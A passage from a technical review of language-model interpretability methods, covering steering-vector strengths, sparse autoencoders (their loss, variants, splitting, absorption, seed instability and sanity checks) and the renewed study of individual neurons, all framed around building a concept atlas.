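This is positive only when x is between 1 and 3. Groups of neurons with different cutoffs could respond to different strengths of the same vector, much as the layer-14 neurons in Qwen respond to different ranges of numbers.

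If the four tasks are causally separable, Hewitt's vector fails Park and colleagues' definition for all of them, because at other strengths it promotes a different task. But the definition only requires each concept to have some suitable direction, so each of the four tasks might have another vector that passes. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Still, the experiments undermine an assumption that an atlas would often rely on, that a vector which passes a steering test for a concept is that concept's own direction.

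### Whether trained vectors are natural

Gradient descent can search all of activation space, including regions that no text would produce. A sceptic could therefore argue that Hewitt's vectors exploit unusual behaviour in the network and are no evidence of the concepts it normally represents. On this view, differences of means and SAE features are more trustworthy because they come from activations on real text.

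Hewitt sees no reason to call vectors made by averaging activations more natural than trained ones. An average of many activations in a high-dimensional space is itself strange, and nobody has settled what should count as a basic feature. Hewitt adds that trained vectors steer better and degrade the text less. Anyone who still thinks naturalness is important needs a definition that excludes the counterexamples, and Hewitt allows that one may exist.

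The first part of this reply is persuasive, since Grant and colleagues found that patching with differences of means also moves activations away from their natural distribution. The point about performance is less relevant, because a vector can steer well through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary text, as Liu and Chen showed with their planted pathways. Performance also depends on the training objective, as shown by the wide gap between AxBench's trained vectors.

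*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* gives the sceptic some further support. It started from a vector that made a model respond with code, then trained new vectors, each perpendicular to all the previous ones, to produce the same later activations. More than 800 of them had similar effects. They cannot all be close to one "code" direction, because the squared cosines between any direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. For 800 vectors, the typical cosine can be no more than about 0.035. A method that finds so many vectors with similar effects does not identify the direction that the model uses for code.

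Two experiments could make the dispute more concrete. The first would repeat Hewitt's tests while limiting later neurons to their ordinary range, as Liu and Chen did. If the four effects disappeared, the sceptic would have a workable, if incomplete, definition of naturalness. The second would collect ordinary texts that show each of the four behaviours and measure how far their activations extend along v. If the texts fell into four groups at the matching strengths, the vector would be hard to dismiss as artificial.

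### Recording strengths and combinations

Until someone settles the question, an atlas has to measure linearity separately for each concept. Hewitt's vector would pass a steering test for any of its four tasks if researchers tried only the best strength for that task. An atlas that stored directions without strengths could then list the same vector under four names. Each entry should give every strength tested and its effects, including behaviours the researchers did not intend.

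Each entry should also state the typical length of the activations, so that readers can interpret the steering strengths. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* points out that steering can change both the length of an activation and its angle to the concept vector. Adding a vector of length 3 at right angles to an activation of length 3 turns the activation by 45 degrees, but the same addition turns an activation of length 30 by less than 6 degrees. An entry that gives only "strength 3" is therefore hard to apply to another layer or model.

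An entry that describes how a concept combines with another has to name the other concept and the method of combining them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first chose the best layer, 16 or 20, and the best strength for each trait separately. It then compared several ways of combining two traits, such as averaging their vectors, removing the part of one that overlaps with the other, or applying each at its own layer. A result for one method may not hold for the others.

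Researchers could not test every combination of concepts for an atlas. The 512 concepts that Beaglehole and colleagues studied form 130,816 pairs, and each pair can be tested at many strengths. Cosine similarity can help researchers choose which pairs to test first, since vectors that overlap are likely to interfere. But it would not help them predict when adding two vectors triggers an unrelated third behaviour, so an atlas should mark untested pairs as unknown even when their vectors are at right angles.

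## Discovering concepts with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a list of concepts to look for, unlike a search with labelled examples. It learns its features from a model's activations on ordinary text, and researchers then interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it. The method assumes that an activation is a sum of concept vectors, and that only a few of the model's concepts are relevant at any point in a text.

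### Encoding an activation

An SAE has two parts. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used at Anthropic, the *encoder* computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here x is the model's activation, eᵢ is a vector that detects feature i, and bᵢ is a number that usually works as a threshold. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation from the active features:

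x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a feature's dictionary vector, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average, over many activations, of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. With this term alone, the SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and none of them would have to be meaningful. The second term penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty is also multiplied by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the dictionary vector, because otherwise the SAE could halve every f and double every d, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

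Suppose activations have two entries and an SAE has four features. Let each feature's e equal its d, every b be −0.5, c be zero and λ be 1. The activation is x = (3, −0.4).

| Feature | Vector | e·x + b | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooking | (−1, 0) | −3 − 0.5 = −3.5 | 0 |
| Past tense | (0, 1) | −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 | 0 |
| Question | (0, −1) | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |

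The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 0). The squared error is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41 and the penalty is 2.5, for a loss of 2.91. A perfect reconstruction would need 3 units of music and 0.4 of question, for a loss of 3.4 from the penalty alone. The loss is therefore lower when the SAE understates the music and omits the faint question.

Four features fit into two dimensions because music and cooking have opposite vectors. In a text about both, the vectors would cancel, so the arrangement works only if the two topics rarely occur together.

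### Variants of the algorithm

*JumpReLU* SAEs give each feature its own threshold and leave any value above it unchanged. Their training penalizes the number of active features instead of their total strength. With a threshold of 0.5 and no b, the SAE in the example would record the music at its full strength of 3 and still ignore the question. *TopK* SAEs reach a similar result by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

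In *Matryoshka* training, named after Russian nesting dolls, the SAE learns to rebuild activations from the first part of its dictionary alone, as well as from the whole dictionary. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) did this with the first sixteenth, eighth, quarter and half of the features. This encourages the SAE to put common, general features first. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found that the early features of their Matryoshka SAEs were active much more often than the later ones.

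A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from its input. Its features describe what the MLP computes, whereas an SAE's features describe what an activation contains. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for several layers, so a concept that persists across layers can have a single feature. An atlas would then not have to list that concept once for every layer.

### Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their previous SAE had covered a model with a single layer, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a large one. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model:

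| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Working features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2 percent | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35 percent | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65 percent | about 12 million |

A feature counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

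The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how closely about 1,000 passages that activated the feature matched the concept of the bridge. Passages with strong activations matched it well, while those with weaker activations were often about other bridges and tourist sights. The team found it harder to check whether a feature is active on every text that its description covers. The "activated by" field of an atlas entry based on such a feature would therefore be better tested for false alarms than for misses.

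When the team clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic reports that Claude also brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. No ordinary text activates the feature that strongly, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the feature does at normal strength.

Removing features that are active at their normal strength gives better evidence. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and set features to zero one at a time. The two that did most to raise the probability of "sad" relative to "happy" represented wanting to be alone and sadness. Apart from features that respond to the start of any text, the most active features included one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be" and one for the word "alone". An atlas that ranked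 features by activity would have missed some of the features that mattered most to the answer.

One feature represented errors in code, a concept that a researcher might not have put on a list. It was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Clamping it to a high value made Claude report an error in correct code. Clamping it to a strongly negative value made Claude ignore a real bug and predict the output the code would have produced without it.

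Most of these features were not just copies of neurons. For 82 percent of the features sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activity. Randomly sampled features were also easier to interpret than randomly sampled neurons, though Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons can be described concisely.

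### Rare concepts and missing features

Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. To see which concepts were missing, they searched for features representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, testing 100 to 200 examples of each. For each one, they gave Claude the concept's name, took the five most active features, had Claude describe each feature, and asked a person whether any description singled out the concept.

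Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the largest dictionary, that was roughly one appearance per 12 million tokens. If the rule holds for larger dictionaries, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens will need a dictionary with about a billion working features.

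A model can represent a concept even when the autoencoder has no single feature for it. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a model could specify New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with another for places in New York State. An atlas built from single features would then have no entry for the city, even though the reconstructed activation identified it.

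The SAEs learned from nearly the same mixture of text as Claude, so the experiment cannot show whether Claude represents rare concepts less distinctly or the SAEs saw too few examples of them. If the SAEs saw too few examples, researchers could fill some of the gaps with relatively little computation by training on texts rich in the concepts they care about. Finding every feature looks much less practical. According to Anthropic, it would have required far more computation with these techniques than training Claude did.

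### Gemma Scope 2 and the releases of 2026

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's activations, so most shared catalogues cover open models. The most extensive is Google's set of SAEs for Gemma 3, released on 19 December 2025. It covers the original and chat versions of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For every layer, McDougall and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features each, and also trained transcoders. They released more variants for four depths in each model, including residual-stream SAEs with about a million features and crosscoders trained on all four layers together.

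Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, and describes the result as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. The tools therefore have many times more parameters than the models they analyze.

Releases in 2026 extended the method to other models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) contains 544 SAEs covering every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Each SAE has about 32,000 to 131,000 features. Based on their listed dimensions, the SAEs have about 250 billion parameters in total, roughly a quarter of Google's figure. Almost none of the features are dead, because training included an extra loss term meant to reduce the number of dead features. In June, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) announced SAEs for three instruction-tuned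 Qwen3 models that Qwen-Scope does not cover. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) trained dictionaries of 1,048,576 features on three layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Companies have also applied SAEs to much larger models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two open SAEs for DeepSeek's R1. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. The main obstacle was collecting the training data. Goodfire needed activations from 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia, which would have taken about a year at 100 tokens per second. The company modified software designed for serving models to customers, which raised the speed to 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight graphics processors. Ten such machines could finish in six hours. The activations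 from just one layer took up about 33 terabytes after compression.

The computation required therefore need not prevent an atlas from covering one layer of a very large model. However, the resulting dictionary may not be a true inventory of that layer's concepts.

### Splitting and absorption

One reason for doubt is that the number of features for a topic depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. This is called *feature splitting*. If it continues indefinitely as dictionaries grow, the model has no definite number of concepts for San Francisco, and each dictionary's level of detail depends on the size its makers chose.

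*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) challenges this view, proposing that models do have basic features and that a larger SAE finds the same common ones as a smaller SAE, plus rarer ones. If so, many features of small SAEs should reappear in all larger ones, and a big enough SAE should contain both a general feature and its more specific versions. Both predictions held for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. The tests used two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search, and the largest SAE had an eighth as many features as Anthropic's smallest.

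The results from Claude partly fit this theory. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest dictionary, which looks like addition rather than splitting. One could test the San Francisco case directly by checking whether any of the eleven features has nearly the same vector as the original and activates on nearly the same inputs. If one does, an atlas could list it as the parent of the other ten.

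*Absorption* is harder to notice. It happens when a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's work. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "bird" and (0, 1) for whatever distinguishes eagles from other birds, so that a text about an eagle has the activation (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild this in two ways:

| Features used | Reconstruction | Penalty with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" at 1 and "eagle" at 1 | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) | 2 |
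| A combined "eagle" feature at 1.41 | 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Training favours the second way because it gives a lower loss. The "bird" feature can then learn not to activate on eagles, while the texts that activate it most are still all about birds. A researcher who read those texts would label the feature "bird" and see no sign of the exception. Similarly, a feature for deception could miss the kinds of deception that have their own features, which would make it an unreliable detector.

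*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports absorption scores from about 3 to 26 percent for eight SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Matryoshka training should help, because a small early part of the dictionary that contains "bird" but not "eagle" still has to rebuild texts about eagles. McDougall and colleagues used it for this release, but they list splitting as an open problem and ask whether Matryoshka SAEs resolve it.

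### The part that no feature explains

SAEs also leave something out of every reconstruction. The usual measure of this is

unexplained share = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − m‖²

where m is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1.

Anthropic's dictionaries may have left as much as 35 percent of the variance unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured two SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B from Google's earlier release. One used about 38 active features per token and left 22.6 percent unexplained. The other used about 76 and left 18.6 percent, so doubling the number of active features reduced the unexplained variance by only four points. Even with a million features, *SAE Interprets MoE* reports 12.6 percent unexplained at layer 4, 25.1 percent at layer 30 and 7.6 percent at layer 46. It finds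 that middle layers are generally the hardest to reconstruct. This is a problem for an atlas because Anthropic chose the middle of Claude as a likely place for abstract concepts.

The missing part seems to matter less for the model's average predictions. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, replacing activations with their reconstructions preserved about 95 to 97 percent of the model's predictive performance on a standard scale. But an average over ordinary text could hide the loss of a rarely needed concept. McDougall and colleagues ask how much SAEs miss, how much this matters in practice, and whether some of the missing part consists of truly non-linear features. Until researchers answer these questions, an atlas should give the unexplained share for each layer, so that readers don't take a missing feature as evidence that the model lacks the concept.

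### Random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random seeds, which set the initial values for training. If an SAE discovered the model's own list of concepts, the seed should hardly matter. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) lists this inconsistency among the method's known failures.

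Such disagreement is unsurprising, because the two sets of features for eagles rebuild the activation equally well, and a real dictionary involves thousands of similar choices. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mathematicians have long known that, without strong conditions, data may not determine a unique sparse dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* also concludes that SAEs can perform well on tests without having reproducible features.

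*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found more stability. SAEs trained on different data shared the features that appeared often in both datasets. These findings are compatible if the unstable features are mostly rare ones, though the experiments used different kinds of model. To guard against instability, people building an atlas could train several SAEs and keep only the features that recur. McDougall and colleagues released SAEs trained with extra random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at selected layers, which is enough for a small start.

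### Tests with known answers and random features

No one has a correct list of a language model's concepts to check an SAE's dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from known vectors. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a weighted sum of about 20 vectors from a set of 3,200 random ones. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, then counted how many of the 3,200 vectors each SAE recovered.

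When all the vectors were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three, which included JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, recovered almost none (one found 3 out of 3,200), even though they explained about 67 percent of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some vectors were far more common than others, all four SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the vectors and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. This agrees with Anthropic's finding about rare concepts. Here, rarity cannot have weakened the vectors themselves, because the researchers put them into the data.

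For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. In the first handicapped version, the dictionary vectors were random and stayed fixed, so only the encoder could learn. In the second, the encoder's detecting vectors were random and fixed. In the third, the dictionary vectors could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual tests can tell whether an SAE has found real concepts, ordinary SAEs should win easily. The table gives the headline results, mostly for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

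| Test | Ordinary SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a feature's activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with the best single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject and keeping the others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still states that people there speak French.

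These results are less damaging than they look, because the best handicapped SAEs were not very random. A vector that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the third version could learn to match concepts much better than random vectors do.

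The stricter versions did worse on two of the tests. With fixed random dictionary vectors, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Detection scores barely fell. In one comparison, the SAE with fixed dictionary vectors and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70, while the SAE with fixed detecting vectors scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. A dictionary with 73,728 features will contain some that match almost any common topic by chance.

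Detection scores and readable descriptions are therefore weak evidence for an atlas entry, and whether language models write accurate descriptions is a separate problem. Reconstruction and editing are stronger evidence, provided that the comparison uses fully random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs. They suggest that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE should show that it clearly beats the handicapped versions.

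### Known and unknown concepts

When researchers already have labelled examples of a concept, an SAE is rarely the best way to detect it. Linear probes beat SAEs on AxBench, even when researchers used labelled examples to choose the SAE feature. Korznikov and colleagues cite other studies with disappointing results for SAEs, including work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) on using SAE features as probes. This is understandable, since a probe can use the whole activation and is trained only to detect the concept, while an SAE feature is trained with thousands of others to reconstruct the activation.

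Defenders of SAEs reply that this comparison is the wrong test, because SAEs are meant to suggest concepts that nobody thought of. *Qwen-Scope* used SAE features to diagnose why a Qwen model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the features by their activity on the faulty answer, found a highly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then answered entirely in English. The researchers did not need to guess the cause beforehand, though this one would have been easy to guess.

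The reply answers the studies of probes well, but not the other objections. Splitting, absorption and dependence on the seed all affect which concepts a search finds and how well their labels fit. Rare concepts are a particular weakness, because researchers are most likely to leave them off a list and SAEs are most likely to miss them.

For an atlas, the two approaches work best in sequence. An SAE feature can first suggest a concept for an entry. Researchers can then write new examples of the supposed concept, including specific cases that the feature might miss because of absorption, and compare the feature with a difference of means or a probe trained on those examples. If the feature doesn't activate on many of them, the entry should use the direction from the labelled examples and say that the SAE was used only to find the concept.

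## Using the model's own neurons as entries

A model's own neurons avoid some of these problems. The set of neurons doesn't depend on a choice of dictionary size or random seed, so two groups studying the same open model start from the same list. A neuron is also part of the model's computation, unlike an SAE feature. Researchers stopped using neurons for other reasons, and several studies from late 2026 argue for going back to them.

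### Why researchers left neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so an atlas could not have listed it under either concept.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, describes two attempts from 2023 to score them. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata had started a project in which language models wrote explanations of neurons. Even by the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7 percent of the neurons counted as interpretable. Both scores depended on the tools as well as the neurons, since a poor explanation can make an orderly neuron look incoherent.

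Also in 2023, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues started from the concepts instead. They trained probes to detect each concept using only k neurons, and varied k. If a probe with one neuron does nearly as well as a probe with a hundred, that neuron carries most of the information about the concept. They found individual neurons that were highly relevant to particular concepts, so some neurons could serve as entries, but it was still unclear how many.

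Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Concepts that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference. In 2022, Anthropic built toy models and reported on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that the origins of polysemanticity could be fully understood in them. If large models work the same way, the choice of which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the concepts with a tool such as an SAE before they can study them.

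Superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe, though. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives others, including non-linear representations and concepts that are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons. For an example of the second, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts with the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both concepts, so it is polysemantic. But the layer stores only as many concepts as it has neurons, and a rotation would align each concept with its own neuron. Superposition would begin with a third concept, whose vector would have to overlap with at least one of the others.

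### How a gated neuron works

The neurons in the first section's example took one dot product with the residual stream. Many current models, including the Qwen and Llama models discussed here, use *gated* neurons, which take two. Each neuron has a gate vector g, a second input vector u and an output vector w. Given an activation x from the residual stream, the neuron computes

n = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

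SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

and adds n times w to the stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost nothing. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron does much at all. When the gate is open, the second dot product decides whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it:

| g·x | u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72w |
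| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28w |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28w |

The last row shows that a positive activation can come from two negative dot products, with the gate nearly closed. An atlas entry that gives only the size of an activation would leave out its sign, so readers couldn't tell in which direction the neuron pushed the model.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (layer 28, neuron 2,760) whose gate is open only when its activation is negative. In practice, the neuron therefore adds −w, which makes the model more likely to write "John". Someone who looked up the words that w favours would get the neuron's effect backwards. Researchers call the two signs of a neuron its *poles*, and an atlas should describe each pole separately.

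### Goodfire's study of Qwen

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire published a study of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, together with a neuron atlas that anyone can browse. The model is a *mixture of experts*. Each of its MLP layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The study tested three ways neurons could be useless as units. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role. Each might respond strongly to a range of inputs that no short description could cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

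Tigges and colleagues tested which activations the model depends on by keeping the strongest ones for each token and setting the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 percent. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6 percent. This is a small average increase for removing so much, though some predictions may have worsened more. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile of its range or below the 3rd, so a useful description can focus on those.

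They then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons drove the neuron and which later neurons used its output. They call each group a *mode*. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by circuit makes sense because two texts that look unrelated may set off the same computation. It also makes a neuron appear to have fewer meanings than grouping by topic would. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

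In the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish, with 95 percent accuracy, passages that made a neuron fire from random text.

This result rules out the problem Anthropic's raters had in 2023, when they could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron. It is much weaker evidence that the descriptions are precise. A random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado or anything like it, so the description "American states" might do as well on this test as "Colorado". A harder test would use passages about Utah, and passages that mention Colorado but leave the neuron inactive.

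Accuracy against random text can also mislead someone who uses the description to search a large collection. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5 percent of the passages that activate it and 5 percent of those that don't. Among a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

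Two other results are more informative. Tigges and colleagues had a model estimate a neuron's activation on each token from the neuron's description, then replaced the real activations with the estimates. For strong activations, this undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. A description that only named the right topic would probably do worse, because the estimates have to be high on the right tokens. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

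The post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that all of this depends on the texts used. It asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers would consult an atlas mainly about such unusual inputs, so an entry should name the kinds of text its description is based on.

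### How sparse the neurons are

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai found the smallest share of neurons it could keep on each token without raising the model's loss by more than 2.9 percent.

The Goodfire figure somewhat understated the share of neurons kept, because it didn't count a shared expert that processes every token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 percent, but they also left the shared expert intact. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. inneratom-ai reduced this to 12 percent, which is still sparse, by ranking all the neurons together.

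Dense models, which have no separate experts, needed to keep more of their neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9 percent and the largest 21.5 percent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three dense families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Explaining a single prediction would therefore mean consulting more entries in a larger model, even if every entry were accurate.

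The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends there, so it can seem selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups of similar tokens from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The same check has not yet been done on Goodfire's model. Its router depends less on what the token is, so the result could well differ.

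### Neurons that grow into related territory

Tigges and colleagues measured how neurons behave in a finished model. Cammarata, a coauthor of the study, has a working hypothesis about how they came to behave that way, which he calls *recursive generalization*. It holds that during training, a neuron keeps its original job and adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To someone who saw only the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated.

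If a network has too few neurons, superposition predicts that it will pack unrelated concepts together, while Cammarata's theory predicts that each neuron will cover a broader category. He tested this on InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After he added later improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars.

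Cammarata also reinterprets an example he helped make famous. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took it as a case of one concept hidden among others in a network. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

These experiments are good evidence that architecture contributed to the old results. Anthropic similarly reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2022 that changing the activation function in language models increased the share of neurons that seemed to match human concepts. But the controlled comparisons come from an image model, and the evidence from language models is less developed. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related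 jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the analysis tool used only the text before them, but they came just before the word "boat".

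A determined rater can connect almost any two topics, so recursive generalization is hard to refute by examining neurons only after training. One fair test would mix real pairs of triggers with random pairs and check whether raters find the real pairs more closely related. Another would follow neurons through training and check whether each new trigger extends an existing one. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90 percent claim.

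Even if the theory is right, an atlas entry for the "do it yourself" neuron would have to list both triggers. The neuron's history would explain why they belong together, but a reader who knew only one could not predict the other.

### Reading a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap avoid part of the argument over what triggers a neuron by asking what the neuron contributes. The "John" neuron activates on text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name. But its output adds "John" in both cases.

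*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, lists five criteria that researchers use for a unit with a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects one concept, it has a short description, it plays one causal role, or it cannot be split further. The "John" neuron arguably plays one causal role but doesn't fire on a coherent set of inputs. Researchers may therefore agree on all the facts about such a neuron and still disagree about whether it has a single meaning, so an atlas should state the criterion behind each judgment.

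Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is strong evidence against the idea that each neuron is an arbitrary bundle of concepts, at least for outputs that words can express. The lens could miss a second effect that has no obvious word, such as keeping track of open brackets.

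They also tested whether layers represent concepts in different ways, which would make a label from one layer useless in another. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. An atlas could therefore group neurons from different layers under one concept by comparing their output vectors, though what triggers each neuron would still need a separate description.

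Facts are harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. They conclude that the model recalls a fact through several paths, each of which people can interpret. If a model has several paths to the same answer, removing one neuron may change nothing even though the model was using it. To fill in the "effect" field of an atlas entry, researchers therefore need to remove related neurons together as well as one by one.

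### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and clues

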